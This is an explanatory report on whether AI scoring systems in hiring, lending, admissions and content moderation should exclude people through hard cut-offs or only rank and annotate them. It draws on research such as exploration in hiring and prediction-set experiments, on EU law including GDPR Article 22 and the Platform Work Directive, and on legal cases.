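# Hard Gates and Soft Rankings: Should AI Exclude People or Only Sort Them?

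## How an AI output becomes a decision about access

Employers, lenders, universities and online platforms use AI systems to help decide who gets an interview, a loan, a place or an audience. Many of these systems give each case a score, usually by estimating from past cases how likely the applicant is to do well in the job or repay the loan. The score has no effect on the applicant until the organisation decides how to use it, which can mean anything from showing it in the corner of a recruiter's screen to sending a rejection email that no employee has read. Some organisations let the software turn people away, while others let it only reorder or label the applications and leave the choice to a person. People who study and regulate these systems disagree about which arrangement is safer.

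### One score, five uses

A woman applies for a bookkeeping job along with 999 other people. The employer's model scores her application 62 out of 100, which ranks it 410th.

The employer could only show the recruiter the applicant's score of 62 beside her CV. It could have the software advise the recruiter by printing "do not interview" next to every application below 65. It could sort the applications by score, which would put her 410th on the recruiter's list. It could send the recruiter a shortlist of the 360 people who scored 65 or more, which would leave her out. Or it could have the software send her a rejection the same night.

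The bare number and the printed advice are annotations. An annotation is a score, label, flag or recommendation attached to a case, and it doesn't change who is on the list or their order. Sorting the pile produces a soft ranking, which reorders people or items but leaves them all available to the reviewer, the human who receives the output and makes or confirms the decision. The shortlist and the rejection email are hard gates, which remove a person or their content from consideration without a human having to act. A hard gate's cut-off is the score below which it removes a case, here 65.

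For the applicant, the main difference between the two gates is that she learns from the email that she is out, while the shortlist leaves her waiting. Small design details can also turn one form into another. If the recruiter's screen opens on the 360 but has a button that shows the other 640, the software has removed nobody, and the "shortlist" is a ranking with a default view. Recruiters may never press the button, however, and a ranking or annotation that settles the outcome in practice, because reviewers stop reading or simply follow it, is a de facto gate.

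All five uses rely on the same model, with the same training data, the same output of 62 and the same mistakes. An accuracy test would return the same figure for each use, so it would reveal very little about what happens to the bookkeeper.

Albright (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, distinguishes predictions from recommendations in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. A prediction estimates what will happen, and a recommendation maps that prediction onto an action. The mapping involves a judgement about what matters, so many different recommendations can fit the same prediction.

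Kentucky changed how its courts used a risk score without changing how they calculated it. From March 2011, the courts scored defendants awaiting trial on twelve questions, such as whether the defendant had another case pending (seven points) or lacked a verified means of support (one point). A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and judges saw the level but not the number. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) recounts that in June 2011 the legislature added a recommendation against money bail, a sum posted before leaving jail, for anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges now received a recommendation for a defendant with 13 points but none for a defendant with 14. Their decisions shifted after the change.

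### Classifying the forms

Albright arranges decision systems on a spectrum of four steps, from least to most reliant on algorithms:

1. Humans decide with no algorithmic information.
2. Humans decide and see an algorithm's predictions.
3. Humans decide and see both predictions and recommendations.
4. Rules based on the algorithm dictate the outcome.

The bookkeeper's score of 62 on the recruiter's screen belongs at step 2, the recommendation "do not interview" at step 3, and both gates at step 4. The sorted list doesn't fit any step, probably because Albright studies bail judges, who rule on one defendant at a time and have no list to sort, unlike a recruiter with a thousand applications. A sorted list gives no verdict on any applicant, but it influences which ones the recruiter notices. It is hard to say whether that involves more or less reliance on the algorithm than a recommendation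 does.

*Mediating access* (Przhedetsky, 2024), a study of rental housing, divides the software that landlords and letting agents use into screening and sorting. Screening searches for an attribute, such as an eviction record, or tests a threshold, such as rent below 30 per cent of income. Sorting covers scores, ratings (a colour or a letter) and rankings. SmartMove, a North American product, gives prospective tenants a score between 350 and 850 with a matching colour, and the Australian product Snug lets landlords order applicants by a "Match Score" out of 100.

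These categories describe the kind of test, not its effect. SparkRental, a US product that checks applicants against criminal databases, shows whether it found a match and how many records it found. Przhedetsky counts that as screening, but this report calls it an annotation, because the applicant stays on the list until somebody acts. Tenant Turner, another US product, eliminates applicants it classes as unsuitable and then sorts the rest, so the landlord's ranked list includes only applicants who passed a gate. Applicants may have no way of telling which process they went through.

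Recruitment systems also commonly apply a gate before ranking. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) formally describes a system that retrieves at most *K* candidates from everyone available, narrows that pool with explicit filters, and then ranks those who remain. Each stage limits the next, so even a perfect ranking cannot include a qualified candidate whom the retrieval step missed. The paper uses a fictional search for a senior engineer as its worked example and warns, among other failures, of software that silently turns a preference or an ambiguity into a hard exclusion. A system can therefore look like a soft ranking to the recruiter and still contain an unintended gate.

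An older distinction concerns how a system affects its user. In the 1980s managers began to rely on decision support systems, programs that help with planning and analysis, and people tended to think of these as simply extending what a manager could do. Silver (1988), in *User Prescriptions of Decision Support System Restrictiveness*, pointed out that such a program also limits its user to some of the possible ways of reaching a decision, and called this restrictiveness. Silver (1990), in *Decision Support Systems*, added a second attribute, decisional guidance, which is the way a system informs or influences people as they use their judgement. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, illustrates both with sales forecasting. A program that accepts no human input is highly restrictive, while another might let users change the forecast and guide them on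 when and how to do so.

A gate restricts the recruiter, who cannot pick a bookkeeper who never reached the list. With automatic rejection, no recruiter makes the choice at all. Rankings and annotations guide the recruiter instead. Silver's work also separates two types of guidance. *Designing Effective Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance* (Parkes, 2010) explains that informative guidance adds material for the user to consider, while suggestive guidance recommends how to proceed. The 62 is informative, and "do not interview" is suggestive.

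The line between restricting users and guiding them is not sharp. Silver (1991) observed in *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support* that guidance can be inadvertent. Any list has to have some order, so an employer who declines to sort applicants by score will still steer the recruiter by listing them by application date or surname. Users also disagree about what restricts them. When Silver had people use three systems and rank them from most to least restrictive, the rankings were similar overall but differed substantially from person to person.

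Neither approach reliably improves decisions. In an experiment on product demand, Goodwin and colleagues (2011), in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, gave people statistical forecasts to adjust. One version of the software prohibited small adjustments, which earlier research had found wasteful. Another advised users to adjust in promotion periods and otherwise leave the forecast alone, and a control group got neither. Neither the prohibition nor the advice improved accuracy. The prohibition reduced needless changes, but it also deterred useful ones and encouraged overly large ones. Users often ignored the advice. Parkes found more benefit from guidance in a study of 122 novices working on an insolvency case, where suggestive guidance helped them make recommendations closer to the experts' view. Neither study concerns access, so the findings apply only loosely to hiring or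 lending.

### The forms in use

The clearest gate in hiring involved no learned score. In 2022, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup. According to the EEOC (2025), the company had programmed its application software to automatically reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and turned away more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. HR Dive reported that one applicant was rejected immediately, reapplied about a day later with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details, and was offered an interview. The company denied the allegations and paid $365,000 to settle. A pending case against Workday, which sells recruitment software, would also involve a gate if the plaintiff is right. He alleges that its screening blocked him from more than 100 jobs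 before employers had considered him, according to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026).

Lenders commonly use an AI output as an annotation. McKay describes lenders whose algorithm predicts the chance of default and whose policy recommends denial below a certain threshold, though an employee often makes the final decision. If the lender stopped consulting the employee, the threshold would become a cut-off.

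Virginia Tech's admissions office also uses an annotation. Until autumn 2025, two people read and scored each of an applicant's four short essays. Fortune (2025) reported that one of the two readers is now an AI model. If the human and AI scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essay, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025). The permitted gap between two human readers had been four points. Exceeding the two-point limit leads to more human review and does not exclude the applicant. Virginia Tech (2025) announced that staff would continue to make all final admissions decisions.

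In content moderation, YouTube's Content ID allows the same output to be used in several ways. The system compares uploads with reference files from copyright owners, and each owner chooses in advance whether a match blocks the video (a hard gate), places advertising on it for the owner's benefit, or only records its viewing figures (an annotation).

Recommender systems mostly rank items. LinkedIn recommends jobs through a multi-stage system of the kind Zhao and Wei describe, in which progressively more compute-intensive models rank a shrinking pool of jobs. The user sees a soft ranking as long as a job missing from her feed still appears when she searches for it.

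### A thousand applicants

To count the gate's mistakes in the bookkeeping example, suppose that 200 of the 1,000 applicants are qualified and that its cut-off of 65 produces the following result. The figures are invented.

| | Qualified | Unqualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate passes | 160 | 200 | 360 |
| Gate refuses | 40 | 600 | 640 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The gate keeps out 40 people who should have got in (wrongful exclusions) and lets in 200 who should have stayed out (wrongful admissions). Being let in at this stage means only that the recruiter will look at the application. The gate rightly excludes 600 people and rightly passes 160.

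How good the gate looks depends on which row or column one reads. It refuses one in five qualified applicants. Yet 600 of the 640 people it refuses are unqualified, so an employer could honestly say that about 94 per cent of its refusals are correct. Raising the cut-off would leave fewer unqualified people in the recruiter's pile but would usually refuse more qualified ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

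A real employer could not fill in the whole table. As McKay notes of lending and bail, a mistake shows up only after a lenient decision, when the borrower defaults or the defendant fails to appear. Nobody learns whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it. Similarly, the employer will discover at interview some of the 200 people it wrongly admitted, but it will probably never identify the 40 it wrongly excluded.

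If the recruiter uses the same scores as a soft ranking, they exclude nobody, and the errors depend on how far down the list she reads. If she stops after 360 applications, the table is the same as before. If she reads further, some of the 40 get another chance, but her own misjudgements are added to the model's.

An auditor of such a system has to decide which of these to measure. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets out two measures. For a tool that moves candidates forward, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share who advance. For a tool that only scores, there may be no selection to count, so the auditor calculates a scoring rate, the share of the group who score above the median of the whole sample. The bookkeeper, whose score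 of 62 ranks her 410th of 1,000, is above the median but below the cut-off, so she would count in her group's favour in the scoring rate and against it in the selection rate.

Whether the rule applies also depends on how the employer uses the AI output. It covers a score, tag, recommendation or ranking only when the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

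### What is in dispute

Those who want AI only to rank or advise argue that a person can still accept someone the model wrongly rated low. Defenders of binding cut-offs answer that a stated rule applied equally to everyone is easier to check than a recruiter's private interpretation of a score. Others think the difference is exaggerated, because a person far enough down a long list is excluded in practice, whatever the designers call the system. A fourth proposal is to let software decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to human reviewers.

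Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about how much harm wrongful exclusions and wrongful admissions do and who bears it, how much a low ranking reduces a person's chances, and whether human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes or mostly go along with them. It is also unclear whether excluding or ranking people gives them a better chance to find out what happened to them and appeal, and who is responsible for the result when a model, its vendor, an employer and a recruiter have all contributed to it.

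## The case for AI that only ranks or advises

Supporters of this position want a person to make the final choice. They need not claim that people judge better than software on average. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Models make mistakes about individual people.
2. A reviewer can see facts that the model lacks.
3. An organisation owes a human judgement to anyone it refuses something important.
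4. A reviewer can still correct a mistake in an ordering, whereas a person the software has excluded is gone.

Three of these premises make a practical argument: the model will get some people wrong, a reviewer may know better, and a ranking lets her act on what she knows. The premise about what organisations owe is moral, and someone could hold it while believing that the model is more accurate than any recruiter.

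Models make errors, and these can be large even when a model does better than the people it would replace. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) trained a model on the interview records of a large American company. Given one interviewee whom the company later hired and one whom it didn't, the model ranked the hired one higher 64 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

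Suppose the bookkeeper scored 62 because of a three-year gap in her CV, and her covering letter explains that she spent those years keeping the books for her family's farm. A recruiter who reads the letter has a fact the model lacked, and can interview her despite her rank of 410th. But at the company that Li and colleagues studied, recruiters never met the applicants at this stage and generally saw no covering letters, because the hiring software reduced each application to a fixed set of fields. Among the people the company interviewed, those whom recruiters were most inclined to pick were no more likely than the others to get the job. So the premise may well hold for an admissions officer who has an essay and a school report, but fail for a recruiter who sees little more than the model's inputs.

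The moral premise is that someone who is refused should be able to put her case to a person who can listen, give reasons and change the outcome, because a refusal can do serious harm. App workers, for example, can lose their income overnight when an app switches them off, as Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Accuracy figures can't settle whether the premise is right. A critic would have to argue that nobody is owed such a hearing, or that applying a fair rule fairly is enough. The premise also has to be limited to important decisions, since nobody thinks every sender blocked by a spam filter is owed a hearing, and people will disagree about which decisions are important.

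The simplest claim is that a ranking is easier to correct than a rejection. If the recruiter's first twenty interviews go badly, or a second vacancy opens, she can scroll down to number 410. She couldn't do that if the software had emailed rejections instead of giving her a ranked list.

### What a gate cannot learn

McKay's point that mistakes show up only after lenient decisions also matters when a model is retrained. A model learns from labels, which are the known outcomes of past cases, and a lender has none for the people it refused. When the lender retrains its model, all the new labels come from people the old model approved, so they can't show whether it was too harsh on those it refused. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

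A wrong cut-off can be self-confirming. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the bookkeeper's employer chose its cut-off of 65 after a trial. It interviewed ten applicants from each band of scores and decided to keep interviewing from any band where at least 30 per cent proved qualified.

| Score | Qualified in the trial | True share qualified | Next 40 interviews | Employer's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
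| 60–64 | 2 of 10 | 40% | None held | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 65–69 | 4 of 10 | 20% | 8 qualified | 12 of 50 (24%) |

By bad luck, the trial made applicants in the low sixties look worse than they are and those in the high sixties look better. The employer soon interviews 40 more applicants in the high sixties, its record for that band falls below 30 per cent, and it raises the cut-off to 70.

The employer never finds out how many applicants scoring in the low sixties are qualified. Another 40 interviews in that band would have turned up about 16 qualified people and brought the record to 18 of 50, or 36 per cent, which is enough to let the band back in. But the gate prevents those interviews, so the record stays at 2 of 10 while the gate operates. A manager who checks the data every year will find that it supports the cut-off each time, so the employer corrects a cut-off that is too lenient but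 keeps one that is too strict.

With a soft ranking, the recruiter can interview someone who scored 62, and the result becomes a label. But if she only interviews from the top of the list, she won't find out how lower-ranked applicants would have done, just as with a hard gate. This also happens without a model. The company in *Hiring as Exploration* rejected 95 per cent of applicants based on their CVs and never learned how they would have done at interview.

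The remedy is to try some of the people one is unsure about, which computer scientists call exploration. Li and colleagues tested exploration on 88,666 applications the company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. They trained two models on the 2016 and 2017 applications. Each model then selected as many of the later applicants for interviews as the recruiters had, updating its estimates after every hundred applicants.

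The standard model chose the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is greater for an applicant whose education, work history and other characteristics are unusual in the training data. When two applicants have the same estimated chance, the exploring model therefore picks the one it has less evidence about. As evidence about such people accumulates, their bonus shrinks, and the model keeps choosing them only if they do well.

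| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Share later hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models were better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. The standard model cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The exploring model's hire rate was five percentage points lower than the standard model's.

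The study had its own selective labels problem. The company had never interviewed many of the applicants the models chose, so Li and colleagues estimated the models' hire rates from the results of interviewed applicants with similar records. These estimates would be too high if recruiters had been rejecting weak applicants for reasons the data didn't capture. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. Applicants passed by strict recruiters did no better afterwards than those passed by lenient ones, so there was little sign of hidden skill in the recruiters' rejections. Hiring decisions are also the company's own judgment, and the study has only limited evidence on how well people went on to do the job.

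These results only partly support the case against gates. They show how much a model can miss when it picks only from groups with a track record. But the recruiters had the lowest hire rate, and the exploring model selects everyone whose score clears a threshold, so a company could run it as a hard gate. An employer that prefers an ordinary gate could get some of the same benefit by interviewing a few randomly chosen people it would otherwise refuse. The learning argument is strong against a gate that never makes exceptions, but it favours a soft ranking only where recruiters actually choose people from lower down the list.

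### Milder responses than removal

In content moderation, supporters of softer measures argue that a platform's response should be proportionate to the violation. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, set out this argument in *Content Moderation Remedies* (2021). He catalogued dozens of other ways platforms have dealt with posts that break their rules, although people tend to assume the only options are to take a post down or leave it alone. For example, platforms can attach a warning label, stop the author from earning money from the post, or show it to fewer people, which is known as visibility reduction or demotion.

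A platform that can only remove a post or leave it up must either treat a careless exaggeration like a deliberate threat or do nothing about it. More options let the platform match its response to how serious the violation is and how sure it is that there was one. Certainty matters a great deal with AI, because its outputs are usually probabilities. Suppose a model flags 100 posts as misleading and is right about 60 of them. If the platform removes them all, 40 authors lose posts that weren't misleading. If it labels them all, those 40 authors are labeled unfairly, but readers can still see their posts and make up their own minds. However, the 60 misleading posts also stay up.

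Some content is too harmful to leave up, even with a label. Images of child abuse, for example, do harm whenever anyone sees them. Some alternatives to removal are also harsher. Goldman's catalogue includes suspending an account, which is usually a far greater loss to the user than one post.

The argument carries over to some decisions about people better than to others. A lender with doubts about an applicant can offer a smaller loan. An employer filling one bookkeeping job must eventually hire or reject each applicant, though it can hold a short phone call before deciding on a full interview.

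### The position in European law

The European Union has written the position into three laws, which differ in how much they ask of the human.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, express a view and contest the decision. Article 22 would cover the bookkeeper's overnight rejection. It normally would not cover a sorted list that a recruiter reads and chooses from. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case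 in 2023 that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The dispute is partly about the word "necessary". At present, if a human could have made a decision equally well, that can count against a company's claim that it needed to automate the decision. Under the proposal, that would no longer be enough by itself to defeat the claim, as Turki (2026) explains in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

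National governments seem to have little interest in the proposed change to Article 22. A draft from the Council, where they negotiate, had dropped it by March 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. A June note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists the planned amendments to the GDPR, and none of them changes Article 22. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), but White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the Parliament can't begin until the Parliament has settled its own position. The law firm Freshfields expects a deal in the first half of 2027. As of December 2026, Article 22 still applies in its original form.

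The AI Act treats many AI systems used in employment, education and credit as high-risk, and Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that she may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a human to make each decision, so this Act would probably let an employer keep a hard gate if a trained employee supervised it. These duties don't bind anyone yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

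The strictest of the three laws covers people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, about 43 million of them in the EU by Simet and Bacciarelli's figure. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. Software may flag a driver for suspected fraud, but only as an annotation. Staff who oversee these systems must have training and the authority to override them, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline staff for doing that job, as the law firm CMS explains in *From gig to guarantee*. This last protection is sensible, because reviewers who fear for their jobs have a good reason to agree with the software.

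Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, but only four did so in time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before, and Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*) adds Lithuania. A directive generally places no duties on private companies until it is put into national law. So in most of the EU, a driver locked out of her app still has to rely on Article 22 and whatever protection her country already offered.

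### Reviewers who do not judge

The moral premise is that organisations owe a human judgement to the people they refuse. One objection is that, even granting this obligation, putting a person somewhere in the process doesn't meet it if that person doesn't actually judge.

Four Uber drivers brought a case of this kind in Amsterdam after the company deactivated their accounts. Its systems had flagged them for suspected fraud, and they argued that software alone had made the decision. Turki reports that, for three of the four, the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the outcome.

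This also weakens the practical argument, because a reviewer who simply confirms the output does not use any extra facts she has or correct mistakes in the ranking. Experiments can test how often reviewers do this.

Supporters can answer that the problem is sham review, and that the Amsterdam ruling shows a court can recognise it. An organisation meets its obligation if it gives reviewers the full file, the power to disagree and enough time. Of these, time adds the most to the cost of review. Li and colleagues cite a study of hiring for software engineers in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. At that speed, one recruiter at the bookkeeper's employer could get through its 1,000 applications in under nine hours, whereas spending ten minutes on each would take about four working weeks.

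## The case for binding cut-offs

Giving reviewers more time and authority only helps if their judgement improves the results. Supporters of binding cut-offs doubt that it usually does. They want employers to set a minimum standard in advance and apply it to everyone, without letting recruiters make exceptions. Part of their argument is about fairness, and would hold even if recruiters and software were equally accurate. The rest is about accuracy, and some of the most direct evidence on accuracy comes from experiments that limited what people could choose.

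### One rule for everyone

Two applicants with the same score get the same result under a cut-off of 65, whereas with a ranking, one of them may get an interview because the recruiter read her CV on a quiet morning or had heard of her last employer.

A fixed rule is also easier to check. An auditor can rerun all 1,000 applications and confirm that the software passed exactly the 360 that scored 65 or more. She can also change one detail of an application and see whether the result changes, which is roughly what the iTutorGroup applicant did by reapplying with a later date of birth. If a recruiter had made both decisions, the company could have said that the recruiter reached a different view on a second look. An applicant who gets a rejection email also knows there is a decision to question.

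Binding cut-offs can also make favours easier to detect. A manager who wants to help a friend's daughter can pick her from 410th place in a ranking, and nobody will think it odd, because the ranking exists for managers to pick from. To get her past a gate, he would have to alter her application or the rule, and either change could leave a trace.

These advantages are real but narrower than they sound. A cut-off treats a 64 and a 65 as differently as a 20 and a 90, although one point may be well within the model's margin of error. The model also compares people only by their recorded data, so it would score the bookkeeper's three years on the family farm the same as three years of doing nothing. Someone still exercises discretion in setting the cut-off. Whoever chose 65 settled the result for 640 people at once, and could have chosen 60 to let a friend in. The argument about auditing supports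 only gates that outsiders can inspect, and publishing the cut-off is of little use to applicants who can't tell how the model scores them.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' overall judgements of people with formulas that combine information the same way every time. He reviewed about twenty studies of outcomes such as success in training and parole violations. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The two were often about equally accurate, and experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which weakens the case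 for letting recruiters overrule a model because they have met the applicant.

One reason for binding cut-offs is that experts are inconsistent. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements that should agree. It describes an insurance company whose underwriters independently priced the same cases. Executives expected two quotes for the same case to differ by about 10 per cent. The typical difference was 55 per cent, so if one underwriter asked for $9,500, another might ask for $16,700. Overpriced quotes lose customers and underpriced ones lose money, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

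A formula has no noise of this kind, but it can make the same mistake every time. A biased cut-off therefore affects more people than a prejudiced recruiter, because it applies to every applicant and she reviews only some of them.

Meehl did see a good reason to overrule a formula. Suppose it predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that he has just broken his leg. The colleague should ignore the formula. But *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) argues that people who are allowed to make exceptions find too many of them. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) reports the same pattern among hiring managers, and *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports it among bail judges.

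Most of the studies that Meehl and Grove reviewed compared an expert with a formula. An employer choosing between a gate and a ranking needs to compare people who are free to depart from a model's output with people who must follow it. Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany have run an experiment of this kind.

### Prediction sets

Their systems let the person choose, but from fewer options. Suppose someone has to say what a blurry photograph shows. A classifier, a model that gives each possible label a probability, processes the photograph first. The system then removes the implausible labels and requires the person to choose from the rest, called the prediction set. Some experts already work under restrictions. Aircraft, for example, have automated systems that prevent pilots from taking certain actions.

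Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, define the set like this:

C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ q }

Here x is the photograph, y is a possible label, and s(x, y) is 1 minus the probability the classifier assigns to that label. A high score means an implausible label, and the set includes every label that scores q or less.

The cut-off q comes from a method called conformal prediction. The designer takes *m* cases whose right answers she knows, called the calibration set, and sorts the scores of those right answers from lowest to highest. She also chooses α, the share of future cases in which she will accept a prediction set that omits the right answer. The cut-off is the score in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

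Suppose the right answers for nine calibration photographs score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. If α is 0.2, the cut-off is the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.70, so a label stays if its probability is at least 0.30. For a new photograph, the classifier gives probabilities of 0.48 for dog, 0.35 for cat, 0.12 for bear and 0.05 for elephant.

| α | Cut-off q | Probability a label needs | Prediction set |
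|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | dog, cat, bear |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | dog, cat |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | dog |

If the photograph shows a bear and α is 0.2, the person has to answer "dog" or "cat", and will be wrong even if she can clearly see the bear. So α is a failure rate that the designer chooses. Raising it shrinks the sets, which makes the choice easier when the right answer is included but leaves the right answer out more often.

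De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, state that the probability that the set contains the right answer is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(m + 1). With an α of 0.2 and nine calibration photographs (m = 9), the probability is between 80 and 90 per cent. With 999 photographs, it is between 80 and 80.1 per cent. Ordinary cut-offs seldom come with such a guarantee. The bookkeeper's employer chose 65 without any figure for how many qualified applicants it would lose.

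### Confined and free choosers

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested whether people do better when they can't choose a label outside the prediction set. They recruited 2,751 people online to label 1,200 photographs that other researchers had distorted with noise. Each photograph showed one of 16 things, such as a bear, a clock or a truck. Under the strict version of the system, participants could choose only from the set. The lenient version encouraged them to do so but added an "Other" option, which let them pick any label outside it. The participants made 194,407 predictions, covering every set the method could produce for each photograph.

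People labelled 76.0 per cent of the photographs correctly without help, and the classifier alone labelled 84.8 per cent correctly. Participants confined to the set were more accurate than those free to leave it at every α value that gave competitive results. The paper plots the two accuracies against α rather than summarising them in a single pair of figures. A simulation by De Toni and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much confinement can help. They modelled people on real participants' unaided answers to equally noisy photographs. With the best α, standard prediction sets raised the simulated people's accuracy from 77 to 92 per cent.

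The real participants who could leave the set tended to leave it at the wrong times. They sometimes found the right label when the set lacked it, but more often they rejected a set that contained the right label and got the answer wrong. Dawes, Faust and Meehl described the same weakness, and this result is direct evidence for restricting people instead of only advising them. But it comes from online workers looking at one collection of photographs. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez want to see the experiment repeated with professionals such as doctors, who might be better at knowing when to leave the set.

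*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea to a series of decisions. In its experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game in which a wildfire spread across a forest of 100 squares. The player put out one burning square each turn. An AI agent scored the burning squares, and the system let the player choose only among those whose scores were close to the best. A setting called ε controlled how close they had to be, from 0, which left the player almost no choice, to 1, which allowed any burning square.

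At the best setting, around 0.1, restricted players did 29.65 per cent better than people playing without help and 2.31 per cent better than the AI agent on its own. The game takes off a point for every square that catches fire, so for every 100 squares that unaided players lost, the AI lost about 72 and the restricted players about 70. The AI alone achieved nearly all of the improvement over unaided play, and the players' own choices added a little more. The experiment shows that narrowing people's choices can work, but it had no group that saw the AI's advice and could ignore it, so advice might have worked just as well.

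### From labels to applicants

In both experiments, the software excluded labels or moves, which can't be wronged. When software excludes an applicant, she loses her chance of the job. Accuracy was the only aim with the photographs, but it can't be when the excluded options are people.

An example from De Toni and colleagues shows that removing the likeliest label can make a person more accurate. Three labels have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of being right. The person choosing never confuses the second label with the third, but she often picks the first by mistake, and when the first is right she can only guess. She is right 49 per cent of the time when given all three labels, and 60 per cent of the time when the system removes the first. A standard prediction set keeps the likeliest labels, so De Toni and colleagues designed an algorithm that can leave them out. This is a sensible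 improvement for labelling photographs, but if the three labels were finalists for a job, the system would be excluding the strongest candidate because the recruiter is bad at telling when to choose that candidate.

The number of possible answers also matters. The photographs had 16 possible labels, but a decision about one applicant often has two, such as "interview" and "reject". If the prediction set contains only one of the two, the software has made the decision, and if it contains both, the recruiter is as free as before. Prediction sets therefore automate some of these decisions and leave the rest to a person, which is a different policy from holding everyone to one cut-off.

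The guarantee is also weaker than it may appear to an applicant. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), which uses the same collection of photographs, calls it a marginal guarantee, one that holds on average over all cases and not for each person or group. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 applicants belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority. If the set includes the right answer for 828 of the majority (92 per cent) and 72 of the minority (72 per cent), the system meets its 90 per cent guarantee but leaves out the right answer three and a half times as often for minority applicants as for majority applicants.

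Even the average guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those in the calibration set. They often don't, so one controlled study, described in *conformal prediction and people* (2024), also tested people on images unlike those the model had learned from. Calibration also requires right answers, which an employer doesn't have for the people it refused. If it calibrates on past interviewees, the guarantee covers applicants like them and may fail for everyone else.

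Finally, the participants and the classifier were looking at the same photograph, so no participant had extra information like the bookkeeper's covering letter. The labelling experiment is good evidence that people misjudge when to overrule a model that has the same information they do. It is much weaker evidence about a reviewer who has information the model lacks, which is the situation that supporters of human review have in mind.

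### When the restriction causes the mistake

A rise in average accuracy can hide cases in which a person would have been right on her own but was wrong because of the system's restriction. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*.

Suppose that people would label 76 of 100 photographs correctly without help. The system leaves the right label off its shortlist for ten photographs, including six that people would have labelled correctly. For the other 90, the shortlist raises the number of correct answers from 70 to 84. Overall accuracy rises from 76 to 84 per cent, which would look excellent in a report, but the system has still made people wrong about six photographs they would have labelled correctly on their own.

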